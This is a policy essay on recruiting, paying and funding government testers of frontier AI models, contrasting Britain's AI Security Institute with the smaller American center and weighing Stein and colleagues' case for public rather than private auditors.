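Nobody has counted the people who can competently assess a frontier model. Most of the places to learn the work are the companies that build such models, and those companies can also pay the most for it. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is a strength for an institute that needs to understand these companies, but a drug regulator would worry if it recruited its senior reviewers from two drug companies and might lose them to the same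 two.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they could not do. If he is right, evaluators need nearly as wide a range of talent as developers, and there is no hope of ending the shortage. He probably overstates the requirement, since an FDA statistician can find a serious flaw in a drug trial without being able to invent the drug. But an evaluator does need at least a few people who know how a model's training could go wrong, and they are the scarcest.

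The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, shows how far the British government has stretched its pay rules to hire AI experts. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. The highest combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles the normal pay. The government also contributes 28.97% of base salary to the employee's pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

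Companies still pay far more than the institute, whose top salary is worth about $195,000. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large awards pull up an average like this, and stock in a private company can lose its value. But even a quarter of the average would be nearly twice the institute's top salary, before counting any salary from OpenAI.

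So the institute has to attract people in other ways. The notice offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and no pressure to produce something a company can sell. This has worked reasonably well. The institute's parent department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and it now has over 100 technical staff. It also decided to open an office in San Francisco to recruit people who live near the companies and don't want to move to London.

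### Britain's money and America's

Britain has paid for this growth. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the 2025 spending review pledged £240 million to the institute, which is £80 million a year if the government spreads it evenly over the three years of the review's day-to-day budgets. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million).

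The American center gets $10 million a year, so Britain's latest increase alone would fund it for 16 years. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center can borrow help from other agencies, and the June order directed the government to widen a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. Even so, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, is spending much less on testing their models than Britain, which has few.

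OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The request may well be sincere, since the center helps developers find weaknesses in their models. A developer also has reasons to prefer a well-funded federal tester that works by agreement over a state regulator that can impose fines.

Britain's package of around £600 million, most of it for purposes other than the institute, also relies on the developers. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new biosecurity program up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the government is adding to the budget of the institute that tests those companies. The credits don't go to the institute's testers, but they give another part of the same government a reason to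 stay on good terms with the two firms.

### The case for government testers

Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should run the most critical safety tests themselves. They compared nine systems of inspection and audit, eight American and one European:

- airworthiness of civil aircraft
- medical software
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in power grids and at defense contractors
- credit ratings of securities
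- company accounts
- radio devices
- large online platforms

They rated each industry on how uncertain its risks were, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much it cost to check a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies usually did more of the work in industries with high ratings. Aviation regulators help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private laboratories do most of this work and the government mainly checks the laboratories.

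Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff or government-appointed experts carry out tests that need deep access to a model or concern national security. Private firms could handle simpler tests and audits of a developer's management and security, under government supervision. The division makes sense because a government can give its own staff security clearances and does not depend on the developer for repeat business.

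They also estimated how many people this would take. They divided the number of relevant staff at each American regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then applied the ratio to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. The medical device ratio gives 100 to 200 people and the aviation ratio 600 to 900, which is why they suggest hundreds. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. If AI revenue reached $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give around 2,900 people, even if the number of frontier developers had not changed.

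A more basic weakness of the comparison is that it describes who does the auditing in each industry, not whether the auditing works. Stein and colleagues scored the potential harm to outsiders from securities ratings as low, and credit ratings came near the bottom of their overall scale, where private auditors do most of the checking. Yet bad ratings contributed to the worst financial crisis in decades. The industry's light public oversight may have been a mistake rather than a sensible response to low risk.

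AI's place on the scale is also uncertain. Accounting scored 1.43 out of 3 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. So the case for government testers depends on believing AI's risks are near the high end. That is easier to believe after the incidents of 2026 than it was in 2024, but the nine cases can't prove it.

### Hiring and political pressure

Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than Stein and colleagues expected. They used salaries to measure how specialized the necessary skills were, and in one of their sources a deep learning engineer earned $182,000 and a medical software engineer $171,000. With a gap that small, a government that can staff the FDA could also staff an AI regulator, but the gap is now many times larger for people who can judge a frontier model.

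Britain's experience suggests that a government can still recruit more than 100 technical people if it bends its pay rules and offers interesting work. Recruiting several hundred would be harder, and two large governments trying to do so at the same time might mostly take people from each other or from the nonprofit evaluators that check the same models.

A regulator with a large staff can still depend on companies. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 people at the FAA do this kind of work, but the agency still lets approved employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification. The FAA's reviewers had not fully understood the flight control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

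Political pressure is the more serious objection in the United States, where the center lost two directors between April and July 2026 and stopped publishing its research. A cabinet secretary cannot dismiss the director of a private evaluator, though the evaluator can lose its access or its donors.

Britain's institute has had less upheaval, but it is also part of a ministry, one that promotes the AI industry. The institute's 2024 progress report described AI as a huge economic opportunity, and the institute has since expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. None of this shows that it has softened a finding, but a minister hoping for a new data center might want an embarrassing report delayed.

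Government can be a good tester when the test is standard and the results are public. Frontier AI has no standard test, and no results that everyone expects to see. With new cars, American officials crash them into walls, measure the effect on the dummies and publish the data, as the Associated Press noted in its story about the center. A minister who wanted to protect a carmaker would have to explain why an expected result was missing.

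Stein and colleagues are probably right that government staff should do the tests that involve classified information or a model's inner workings, because a private firm paid by the developer would be a worse choice. But what happened at the American center that year is a strong argument against giving a public body a monopoly on testing. Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the halt in publication, pointed out that outside researchers build on the center's published work. Those researchers could also repeat a sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. They would need access that did not depend on the developer or on the official whose work they were checking.
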